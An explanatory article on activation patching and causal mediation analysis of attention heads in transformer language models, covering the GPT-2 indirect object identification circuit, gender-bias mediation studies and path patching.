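# Causal mediation and activation patching of individual attention heads

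## Attention heads and how to intervene on them

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores the activity of one part, then runs the network on a second input, replacing that part's activity with the stored activity. If the output changes, the part has a causal influence on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique, though some researchers use one or another of these names only for a particular variant. The network here is a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and the parts are its attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer and move information from one place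 in the text to another.

### From text to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept separately for each position. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

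After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The odds between two tokens a and b therefore depend only on the difference between their logits:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(logit(a) − logit(b))

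Most of this literature uses an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, using single-token first names so that prompts from the same template line up position by position.

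The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, while a mid-sized open model such as Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject, was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since these sentences can also continue with words such as "the" or "her". Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. They write a head as "layer.head" and count from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

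### Inside a head

Take the residual stream vector x at each position. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to obtain three shorter vectors: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. In GPT-2 small each of these is a twelfth as long as x. To decide where position i should read from, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and applies a softmax across the positions. The resulting weights A_ij are non-negative and sum to one. They form the head's attention pattern, and to say that a head "attends to" a token means that the token's weight is large. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream with a fourth matrix, W_O:

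output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so each head's contribution is a separate term in the sum. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula also separates two functions. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it reads there and how it writes that information at the destination.

The softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores. Suppose a head at the last position has scores of 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for "store". The weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the score for "John" rises to 3, the weight on "Mary" drops to 0.49, although the score for "Mary" is still 3.

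### Why looking is not enough

Attention patterns are easy to plot, but the tokens with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued this because they could often find a very different set of weights that gave the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a diagnostic test they proposed. Both papers predate the current generation of language models, but the formula above shows the difficulty. A weight sets how much of a value vector enters the average, but that vector may be short, or the other terms may cancel it.

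In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured how well attention weight predicts a token's contribution in Llama 3.1-8B. They defined contribution as the share of the attention layer's output, along the output's own direction, that comes from that token. Attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution. Much of the mismatch comes from the first token of the text, which receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Excluding that token raises the explained variance to 45%, and also accounting for the direction of the value vector raises it to 83%. The contribution measure covers only the layer's output, which later layers may or may not use. A small contribution also doesn't prove that a token is irrelevant, because the model's predictions got worse when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero.

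A more direct check is to change the attention and observe the effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bias in every head towards articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but GPT-2's behaviour did not change. The experiment is weaker than it first looks because they confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, while their null results extend to distances of 40 to 90.

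Decoding a property from a model's internal activity similarly doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a property, such as whether a statement is true, from that activity. Because information lingers in the residual stream, a probe may well find something that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists this among the standard objections to probing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested it on a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B by splitting the model's activity into thousands of component features and removing small groups of them. Removing features that had large weights in the probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of the True/False answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features that ranked high on both probe weight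 and answer sensitivity flipped up to 27%.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports that patching some final-layer activity has no effect on the answer, even though a probe can easily read the count from it. It also reports middle-layer activity that flips the answer when patched, although a probe recovers little of the count there.

### Three runs and a score

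Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic experiment for intervening on a head, which takes three runs of the model. The clean run uses the prompt that produces the behaviour, and the researcher stores the activity of every head. The corrupted run uses a matched prompt with a different correct answer. For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and makes "John" correct. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one head's output with its output from the clean run. All later layers then compute as usual on the altered residual stream, so the effect may reach the output by any route, including through other heads.

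The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts above are in English, call for a name, and contain the same two people. Heads that deal with these shared features behave alike in the two runs, so swapping their activity has little effect. Setting a head's output to zero instead removes everything the head does. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre identifies the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that handle the language.

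To compare heads, Zhang and Nanda put the logit difference on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the corrupted behaviour, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The following example uses invented logits, and the logit difference is always "Mary" minus "John".

| Run | Prompt | Activity of the chosen head | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
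|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | … John gave a drink to | its own | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | … Mary gave a drink to | its own | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Patched | … Mary gave a drink to | from the clean run | 12.9 | 14.1 | −1.2 |

The score is (−1.2 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.3. Patching one head out of 144 has moved the output 30% of the way back, though "John" still has the higher logit. At a score of 0.5, the two names would have equal logits. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A second head whose patch gave a difference of −3.6 would score −0.1, because its clean activity pushes the output further from the clean answer. If the clean and corrupted prompts give nearly the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the score means very little.

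The logit difference suits this purpose because, unlike probability, it is unaffected by a component that raises the logits of both names equally. Researchers call the version of patching described here denoising, and they call the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into the clean run, noising. A full sweep in either direction needs one patched run per head for each prompt. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, which takes 72,000 patched runs for GPT-2 small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads.

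### Which part of the head to replace

Zhang and Nanda replaced the head's whole output at every position in the prompt. This is the broadest patch, so it doesn't show at which positions the head's output matters or which of the head's two functions matters. Narrower patches test these separately.

| Replaced with clean activity | What the patch tests |
|---|---|
| Query at one position | whether it matters what the head looks for from that position |
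| Keys | whether it matters which features of the other positions the query can match |
| Attention pattern | whether it matters where the head reads from, however the queries and keys produced that pattern |
| Values | whether it matters what the head picks up from the places it reads |
| Output | whether the head matters at all, by any of these means |

The entries are related. Replacing a query together with all the keys it meets reproduces the clean attention pattern, and replacing the pattern together with all the values reproduces the clean output. The separate effects need not add up, however. Write A and V for the corrupted pattern and values, and A′ and V′ for the clean ones. Then, leaving out the fixed matrix W_O,

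A′V′ − AV = (A′ − A)V + A(V′ − V) + (A′ − A)(V′ − V)

A pattern patch gives the first term on the right, and a value patch gives the second. The third term appears only when both the pattern and the values change, so patching either one alone can have a weak effect even when patching the head's whole output has a strong one.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used such patches on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to give the letter inside a named shape. They built pairs of runs that differed in both image and question, so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter. Replacing the queries of eight heads at the word for the shape made the model answer for the shape named in the other run's question in 81.0% of cases. Replacing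 the image keys of eight heads made it locate the shape named in its own question using the other image's layout in 83.1%. Replacing both made it choose the other run's panel in 95.0%.

Replacing the values that the relevant heads read from the image left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues interpret this as the values carrying the panel's location, which was the same in both images, so the patch transferred nothing new. This is more plausible than the values not mattering.

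The IOI pair has the same problem in a stricter form. The two prompts are identical for their first nine tokens, and a position in GPT-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Every activation at those positions is therefore the same in both runs, and patching any of them has an effect of exactly zero. That includes the keys and values at the first "Mary" and the first "John". A head that copies a name from there to the end of the sentence may be indispensable, but patching its values at those two positions will never reveal this. Only patches at the last five positions can have an effect, which leaves 720 of the 2,016 possible single-position patches of a head's output to try.

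### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2 small, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory (Go and Park, 2026, *PeekKV*). Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, while Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B each have 32 and 8 (Wessel, 2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*). Counting from one, query head h belongs to group ⌈h × groups / heads⌉ (*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, 2026). In Llama 3.1-8B, heads 1 to 4 therefore share the first set of keys and values, and heads 5 to 8 share the second.

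Each query head still has its own query, attention pattern and output, and patching these works as before. For instance, Wessel recorded the outputs of 16 of Gemma 2-2B's 208 heads on prompts with ten worked examples of an abstract pattern. Inserting these outputs into prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%.

In Llama 3.1-8B, four query heads share each key and value, so overwriting a shared key or value affects all four heads, and the score measures their combined effect. TransformerLens, the software library that Wessel used, avoids this by making a separate copy of the key and value matrices for every query head. The copies leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, and a researcher can patch one head's copy alone. However, if only that head's keys are patched, it uses clean keys while the other three heads in its group use corrupted ones, a combination that no input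 could produce in the original model.

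## Direct and indirect effects: the gender-bias studies

Patching a head measures how much of the effect of changing a prompt passes through that head. Epidemiologists had long faced the same problem, because an exposure can cause a disease partly directly and partly through an intermediate variable that it changes. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that the usual way of separating the direct and indirect effects, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. Even a crossover trial, in which each participant spends time both on and off the treatment, doesn't separate them without special assumptions.

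### The drug and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the definitions that researchers later applied to neural networks. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which the drug acts on the outcome.

Take one patient, and let Y(d, a) be the outcome with drug status d (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and aspirin intake a. Let A₀ be the aspirin this patient would take without the drug, and A₁ the aspirin they would take with it. Then

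total effect = Y(1, A₁) − Y(0, A₀)

natural direct effect = Y(1, A₀) − Y(0, A₀)

natural indirect effect = Y(0, A₁) − Y(0, A₀)

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Pearl calls these effects natural because the aspirin dose depends on the patient's own habits, whereas a controlled direct effect fixes the same dose for everybody. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work without the headaches needs the natural direct effect, since people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts.

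The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The patient recovers with the drug and not without it, so the total effect is 1. But the natural direct effect (the drug without aspirin) and the natural indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are both 0. The total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, withdrawing the drug while the patient keeps taking aspirin has an effect of −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total.

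The mixed terms, Y(1, A₀) and Y(0, A₁), are difficult to estimate in patients. A doctor who gives the drug observes A₁ but cannot observe A₀, what the same patient would have done untreated. Epidemiologists still disagree about how to interpret such "cross-world" quantities and what assumptions are needed to estimate them (reviewed in Naimi, 2014).

### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

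With a network, the sentence takes the place of the patient. A researcher can run the original sentence and an altered version, then run the altered sentence with a head's original activity patched in and the original sentence with the head's altered activity patched in. Because the weights stay the same and no run affects the next, the researcher can observe all four outcomes for the same sentence. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which introduces the method for language models. The researcher doesn't have to assume anything about unobserved behaviour, although an average effect still depends on which sentences they chose.

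A head's natural indirect effect is the change in output from patching its activity on the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt. This is noising if the original prompt is the clean one. The natural direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the head's activity doesn't. For one head out of 144, this is usually almost the whole total effect, so it measures the effect of the rest of the network, not how strongly the head writes to the output.

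### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues used the method to find where GPT-2 models produce gender bias. They measured bias as a ratio, the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. A ratio below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. Their worked example replaces "nurse" with "man":

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
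| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

They express every effect as a proportional change in the ratio, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Dividing the percentages without rounding in between gives 93.8.)

This example comes from Vig and colleagues' experiments on neurons (single coordinates of the model's internal vectors) rather than their experiments on attention heads. The neuron experiments used their Professions dataset, which combines 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The researchers replaced neuron activity at the profession word.

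### Swapping the pronoun

The attention-head experiments used sentences from two existing tests of gender bias, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The bias ratio is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", where the probability of a phrase with several tokens is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The alteration changes "she" to "he". If the model relies on the stereotype, this makes the farmer the more likely referent and raises the ratio.

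The mediator here is a head's attention weights, not its output. In the patched run, the prompt still ends in "she", but one head distributes its attention from that word as it would if the word were "he". As with the IOI pair, the keys and values before the altered word are identical in both runs, so a head's output at the pronoun can differ only because of its weights or the pronoun's own value vector. The patch transfers only the difference in weights.

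Vig and colleagues report these total effects, including a control with random weights:

| Model | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

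On Winobias, changing "she" to "he" raises GPT-2 small's ratio by about 25% on average, but this average excludes many of the sentences. By default, Vig and colleagues dropped every Winobias and Winogender sentence with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of the positive ones. This filter leaves 87 of 160 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small and raises the average effect from 0.115 to 0.249. For DistilGPT-2, the average rises from 0.012 to 0.118. The filter makes sense for locating heads, since a sentence without an effect gives nothing to locate, but the filtered averages are a poor measure of how biased the models are.

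The filter also complicates the random-weights control. On the Professions dataset, the effect is 0.12 in the untrained network and 112.28 in the trained one, so training clearly produces it there. On Winobias, the untrained network still has an effect of 0.07, more than half the figure for DistilGPT-2. If the default filter applied to the untrained network too, some positive effect was certain to appear, because the filter keeps the sentences in which chance produced one. The pattern across heads is the better evidence from this control. In the trained GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers have much larger indirect effects than the rest, and the random network shows no such concentration.

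Head 5.10 has the best-known role. In an example sentence, it attends directly to the stereotypical referent, while head 5.8 attends to the words after that referent and head 4.6 attends to the anti-stereotypical referent. In 2019, Jesse Vig had already linked head 5.10 to coreference, the matching of pronouns to nouns, by inspecting attention patterns. Head 5.10 may well be a general pronoun-matching head that the stereotype happens to influence, rather than one specific to gender bias.

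### Are the effects sparse?

Vig and colleagues concluded that gender bias is sparse, synergistic and decomposable. Sparsity means that a few components account for most of the effect. To test this, they had to choose sets of heads, but they couldn't try every set because there are about 770 trillion ways to choose 10 heads from 144. They used two shortcuts instead. Top-k selection patches each head alone, ranks the heads by indirect effect and takes the k highest. Greedy selection starts with the best single head, tries each remaining head together with it, keeps the best pair, and continues adding one head at a time. Choosing ten heads takes 144 interventions per sentence with top-k selection and 1,395 with greedy selection. Greedy selection can account for heads that duplicate or reinforce each other, but neither method guarantees the best set.

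On Winobias, patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. The first six heads that greedy selection picked were in layers 4 and 5. In the other GPT-2 models tested, 4–8% of heads were enough.

This result doesn't imply that the other 134 heads do nothing, because many heads have negative effects, which can cancel positive ones. Suppose ten heads each contribute +1, 67 contribute +0.1 and 67 contribute −0.1. Patching all of them gives a total of 10, and so does patching the top ten alone, but the absolute values of the other 134 contributions add up to 13.4. The real distribution is somewhat similar. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, repeated the attention-weight experiments on several models and found that roughly half the heads raise the measure and half lower it.

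The single-head results still support sparsity, more strongly for Winobias than for Winogender. In GPT-2 small, the best single head scored 0.105 on Winobias, and the best 14 heads that greedy selection found scored 0.111. On Winogender, the best single head scored 0.019 and the best 14 scored 0.040.

### Do the heads interact?

Vig and colleagues patched each attention head separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of patching all heads at once. The two differed by only 0.7–11.3%, so they concluded that the heads work largely independently. They call the neurons "synergistic", meaning that they amplify one another. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects sum to 4.0, while their joint effect is 112.3.

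The ratio measure could produce much of this contrast, because ratios of probabilities multiply when logit differences add. If ten neurons each add enough to the logit difference to multiply the ratio by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6 on its own, and these effects sum to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, an effect of 109, although no neuron influences any other. The distortion nearly disappears for small effects. Two heads with effects of 0.1 each have a joint effect of 0.21 instead of 0.2. GPT-2 small has a total effect of only 0.25 on Winobias, so its heads would look almost additive on this measure as long as their effects added up in the logits.

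A comparison of selection methods gives a better test. If the heads' effects simply added up, the k heads with the largest individual effects would be the best possible set of k, and no search could beat top-k. Yan and colleagues compared top-k with a gradient-based search. Their search gives each head a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far its attention weights move towards those from the altered prompt, adjusts all these numbers together, and gradually pushes them to 0 or 1. The scores on Winobias were:

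| Model | Top-k, 10% of heads | Search, 10% | Top-k, 40% of heads | Search, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.752 | 0.415 | 2.747 |

In the GPT-2 models and Qwen3-1.7B, the search improves little on top-k, which fits the near-independence that Vig and colleagues reported. In Llama-3.2-1B, it finds a set of heads more than six times as effective as the set top-k picks. Multiplying ratios doesn't easily explain this. If each head multiplied the ratio by a fixed factor, top-k would still pick the best set for any single sentence, though not necessarily for an average over many sentences. So near-independence is a finding about particular models, and single-head scores can be a poor guide to a group's combined effect.

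### Do the direct and indirect effects add up?

Decomposability is the claim that the total effect roughly equals the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. As the aspirin patient shows, this need not hold in a nonlinear system. It holds if patching a head changes the ratio by the same amount whether the rest of the network is processing "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues checked this condition for every head and Winobias sentence by plotting one change against the other. A straight-line fit had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the two changes agree well on average but can differ noticeably for a particular head and sentence.

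Checking that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect is an easy test for single heads. When a head's indirect effect is close to zero, freezing that head hardly matters, so the direct effect alone is close to the total. Patching all heads together is a harder test, and the effects still approximately added up. In every GPT-2 model except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect through the attention weights was larger than the direct effect. The rest of the total effect must come through other routes, such as the vector for "he" or "she" itself, which may favour one continuation whatever the occupations are.

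### What the ratio and the two pronouns leave out

A ratio doesn't show which of its two probabilities changed. It also has no upper limit, so a sentence with a denominator near zero can dominate an average. When Yan and colleagues searched for influential neurons instead of heads, 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium gave a score of 68 million, which mostly reflects one probability falling towards zero. Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three other measures and found the same broad pattern, though it was less sparse.

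The ratio of "he" to "she" also leaves out "they". Vig and colleagues acknowledged this and ran extra neuron experiments with "person" as the neutral word and "they" as the pronoun. The total effect for GPT-2 small was 7.5, but they couldn't separate singular "they" from the plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", for example, "they" may refer to other people. The omission matters more for some later models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten models, and for Llama-70B it is "they" for accountants, architects, bakers and chefs, among others. In the same table, "she" is the most likely pronoun for most of these occupations in Olmo-7B, so even which pronoun counts as "stereotypical" varies between models.

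Replacing "nurse" with "man" creates another problem. *GKnow* (2026) distinguishes stereotypical gender, as in "nurse" and "she", from factual gender, as in "woman" and "she". The swap replaces a word that carries a gender stereotype with one whose meaning includes a gender, so a component that only passes on factual gender, which any competent model needs, will receive a high "bias" score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still includes a version of this swap among its tasks for testing circuit-finding methods. The pronoun swap in the head experiments has a milder form of the problem, because a model has to distinguish "she" from "he" before it can apply any stereotype.

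### Mediation before and after debiasing

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used the same effects to study how debiasing changes a model internally. They trained GPT-2 small further on text with the genders swapped, or with increased dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. The total effect on profession sentences fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with gender-swapped text and to 1.86 with dropout. These figures need care because they can't be plain averages of the separate figures for male and female professions. Each model's overall figure is no higher than either of those, and usually lower than both. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares stereotypical with less stereotypical sentences, gender-swapped text reduced the bias score slightly but dropout raised it.

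The total effect fell more, to only 0.12, after Jeoung and Diesner fine-tuned the model to detect toxic comments, which they did not intend as debiasing. They suggest that fine-tuning may work as an additional debiasing step, but the model may instead have become worse at predicting pronouns altogether. The total effect measures how strongly the prediction responds when "man" or "woman" replaces the profession, so a model that no longer responds to those words will also score low. Vig and colleagues got the same 0.12 from a GPT-2 small with random weights, although on a larger set of templates.

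The heads with the largest indirect effects also changed. They were in layer 0 in the original GPT-2 small, in layers 1 and 5 after training on gender-swapped text, and in layer 10 after the toxicity fine-tuning. Head 5.10 was among the top three only in the model trained on gender-swapped text. The layer 0 result is hard to reconcile with that of Vig and colleagues, who found middle-layer heads in the same model on the same dataset. Jeoung and Diesner don't discuss the difference.

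### Three ways of finding the heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, tested whether different methods find the same heads in GPT-2 small. They used an enlarged Professions dataset of 5,083 sentences and replaced activity at the last position, usually the word "that" or "because". These words have no gender, so information about the profession can reach that position only through attention heads.

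They compared three methods:

- Mediation analysis patched each head's output and took the ten heads with the largest indirect effects.
- Automated circuit discovery worked on connections between components, removing one after another as long as the model's behaviour on the task survived.
- DiffMask+, their own method, learned a mask over all heads at once. Training rewarded a large change in the predicted pronoun and penalised both the number of heads involved and changes to the rest of the model's predictions.

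Five of the top ten heads were common to all three methods. This is far more than chance would predict, since even two random sets of ten heads would share fewer than one on average. But the methods don't confirm each other fully independently, because they all used the same sentences and the same swap, and any flaw in the contrast between "nurse" and "man" would affect them all.

Most of these heads were in the final layers rather than the middle ones. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset, because the earlier head experiments tested coreference. That is plausible, but the methods also differed. Vig and colleagues altered the last word of the prompt and replaced attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues altered a word near the beginning and replaced head outputs. It is unclear from this comparison which of these differences changed the result.

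They then tested whether the located heads were useful for reducing bias. They fine-tuned different parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns and measured the percentage improvement over the original model. Negative numbers mean the model got worse. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Perplexity |
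|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | −44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | −12.6 |
| Ten random other heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | −17.0 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5 | 1.4 | −16.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | −17.5 |

The located heads did clearly better than random ones on CrowS-Pairs but slightly worse on Winobias, where fine-tuning the last four attention layers worked much better. Chintam and colleagues point out that heads that contribute to one form of gender bias may not contribute to another. A head's indirect effect on "The nurse said that" is evidence about similar sentences, and it may not extend even to a different test of occupational stereotypes.

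### Newer models and shared heads

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (*Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, 2025) found a similar instability in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They looked for the connections between components that produce demographic and gender bias, and found most of them in a few layers. The set changed when they fine-tuned the models, even on material unrelated to bias. Removing the connections reduced biased output but also affected the models' ability to recognise names and judge whether sentences are grammatical.

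*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads without intervening on them. It scores each head in three Qwen models by how much more the head attends to a stereotypical answer than to an anti-stereotypical one. Clusters of heads, in Qwen2.5-7B mainly around layers 8 and 14–17, attended more to whichever biased answer the model went on to give. Pearman and colleagues conclude that these heads appear to play a decisive role in the choice of answer. Their data can't establish this, because the heads may only reflect an answer already determined elsewhere in the network. Their probes give some reason for doubt, since they predicted the answer just as well from layers where the heads showed little preference. The natural next experiment would be to patch these clusters' attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did for heads in GPT-2.

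*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) intervenes on models that rank documents for a search query. It uses path patching, which follows a component's effect along a chosen route, to trace differences in ranking scores between gendered versions of a text to five heads in the last two layers of a DistilBERT model. The same five heads appear in all three gender comparisons. They also carry information about whether the query's words match the document's, so switching them off to remove the gender effect would probably make the search results worse.

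## Path patching: the effect of a head along one route

The score from patching a head's output combines the head's effects along every route. In the IOI task, one head might write "Mary" at the end of the sentence, while another only influences where the first one attends. Patching either head would weaken the model's preference for "Mary", so both could get the same score.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also reads A's output and boosts or dampens the result. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It passes a head's altered activity only to selected later components, while everything else still receives the original activity.

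### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Path patching can measure a head's direct effect on the output, the part of its influence that doesn't pass through later heads. Here the head is the cause and the later heads are the mediators, so this effect differs from Pearl's natural direct effect, in which the prompt is the cause and the head is the mediator.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. A writing head adds 2 to the logit difference whenever an earlier steering head has its original activity, and adds nothing otherwise. The remaining heads add 2 on the original prompt and nothing on the altered one.

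| Intervention | Steering head | Writing head |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the head and let later heads respond (natural indirect effect) | −2 | −2 |
| Alter the prompt but keep the head's original activity (natural direct effect) | −2 | −2 |
| Patch the head and freeze all later heads (head's direct effect on the output) | 0 | −2 |

Both of Pearl's effects are the same for the two heads. Only the last intervention separates them.

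### Four runs of the model

Wang and colleagues call the head under test the sender. The receiver is whatever the sender might influence: the query, key or value of one or more later heads, or the residual stream after the last layer. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every head's output.
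3. Run the original prompt again, replacing the sender's output with its output from run 1 and freezing all other heads at their outputs from run 2. The MLPs and layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream before a component reads it) recompute as usual. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver with the saved value. Everything after it recomputes normally.

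The score is the change in logit difference between run 2 and run 4. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair consisted of an IOI sentence as the original and the same sentence with three unrelated names as the altered version.

In this example, head 7.9 is the sender and the query of head 9.9 is the receiver. Head 7.9 could affect 9.9 through a head in layer 8, but run 3 freezes those heads, so 7.9's altered output can change the query only through the residual stream and the MLPs in between. Run 3 doesn't measure how this change affects the model's answer, because 9.9's output is frozen too. Run 4 gives 9.9 the new query and lets the effects propagate to the answer, including through the heads in layers 10 and 11. If the receiver is the final residual stream, run 3 already measures the effect on the answer, because no heads come after the receiver.

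An effect counts as "direct" here if it passes through no other head, even if it passes through an MLP before reaching the output.

### Working backward from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and looked for heads that affect it directly. They then made those heads the receivers and looked for the heads that influence them, and so on towards the input:

| Receiver | Senders with a large effect | Name of the group |
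|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers |
| Final residual stream | 10.7, 11.10 (opposite sign) | Negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate-token heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | "Fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads |
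| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads |

The last eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backup heads, which take over when the name movers are disabled. The path-patching scores show that these heads matter along particular routes. The heads' names describe what they do along those routes, and Wang and colleagues tested those descriptions separately.

#### Heads that write the name

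At the final position, the name movers' attention to the indirect object ("Mary" in the example) averaged 0.59. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81).

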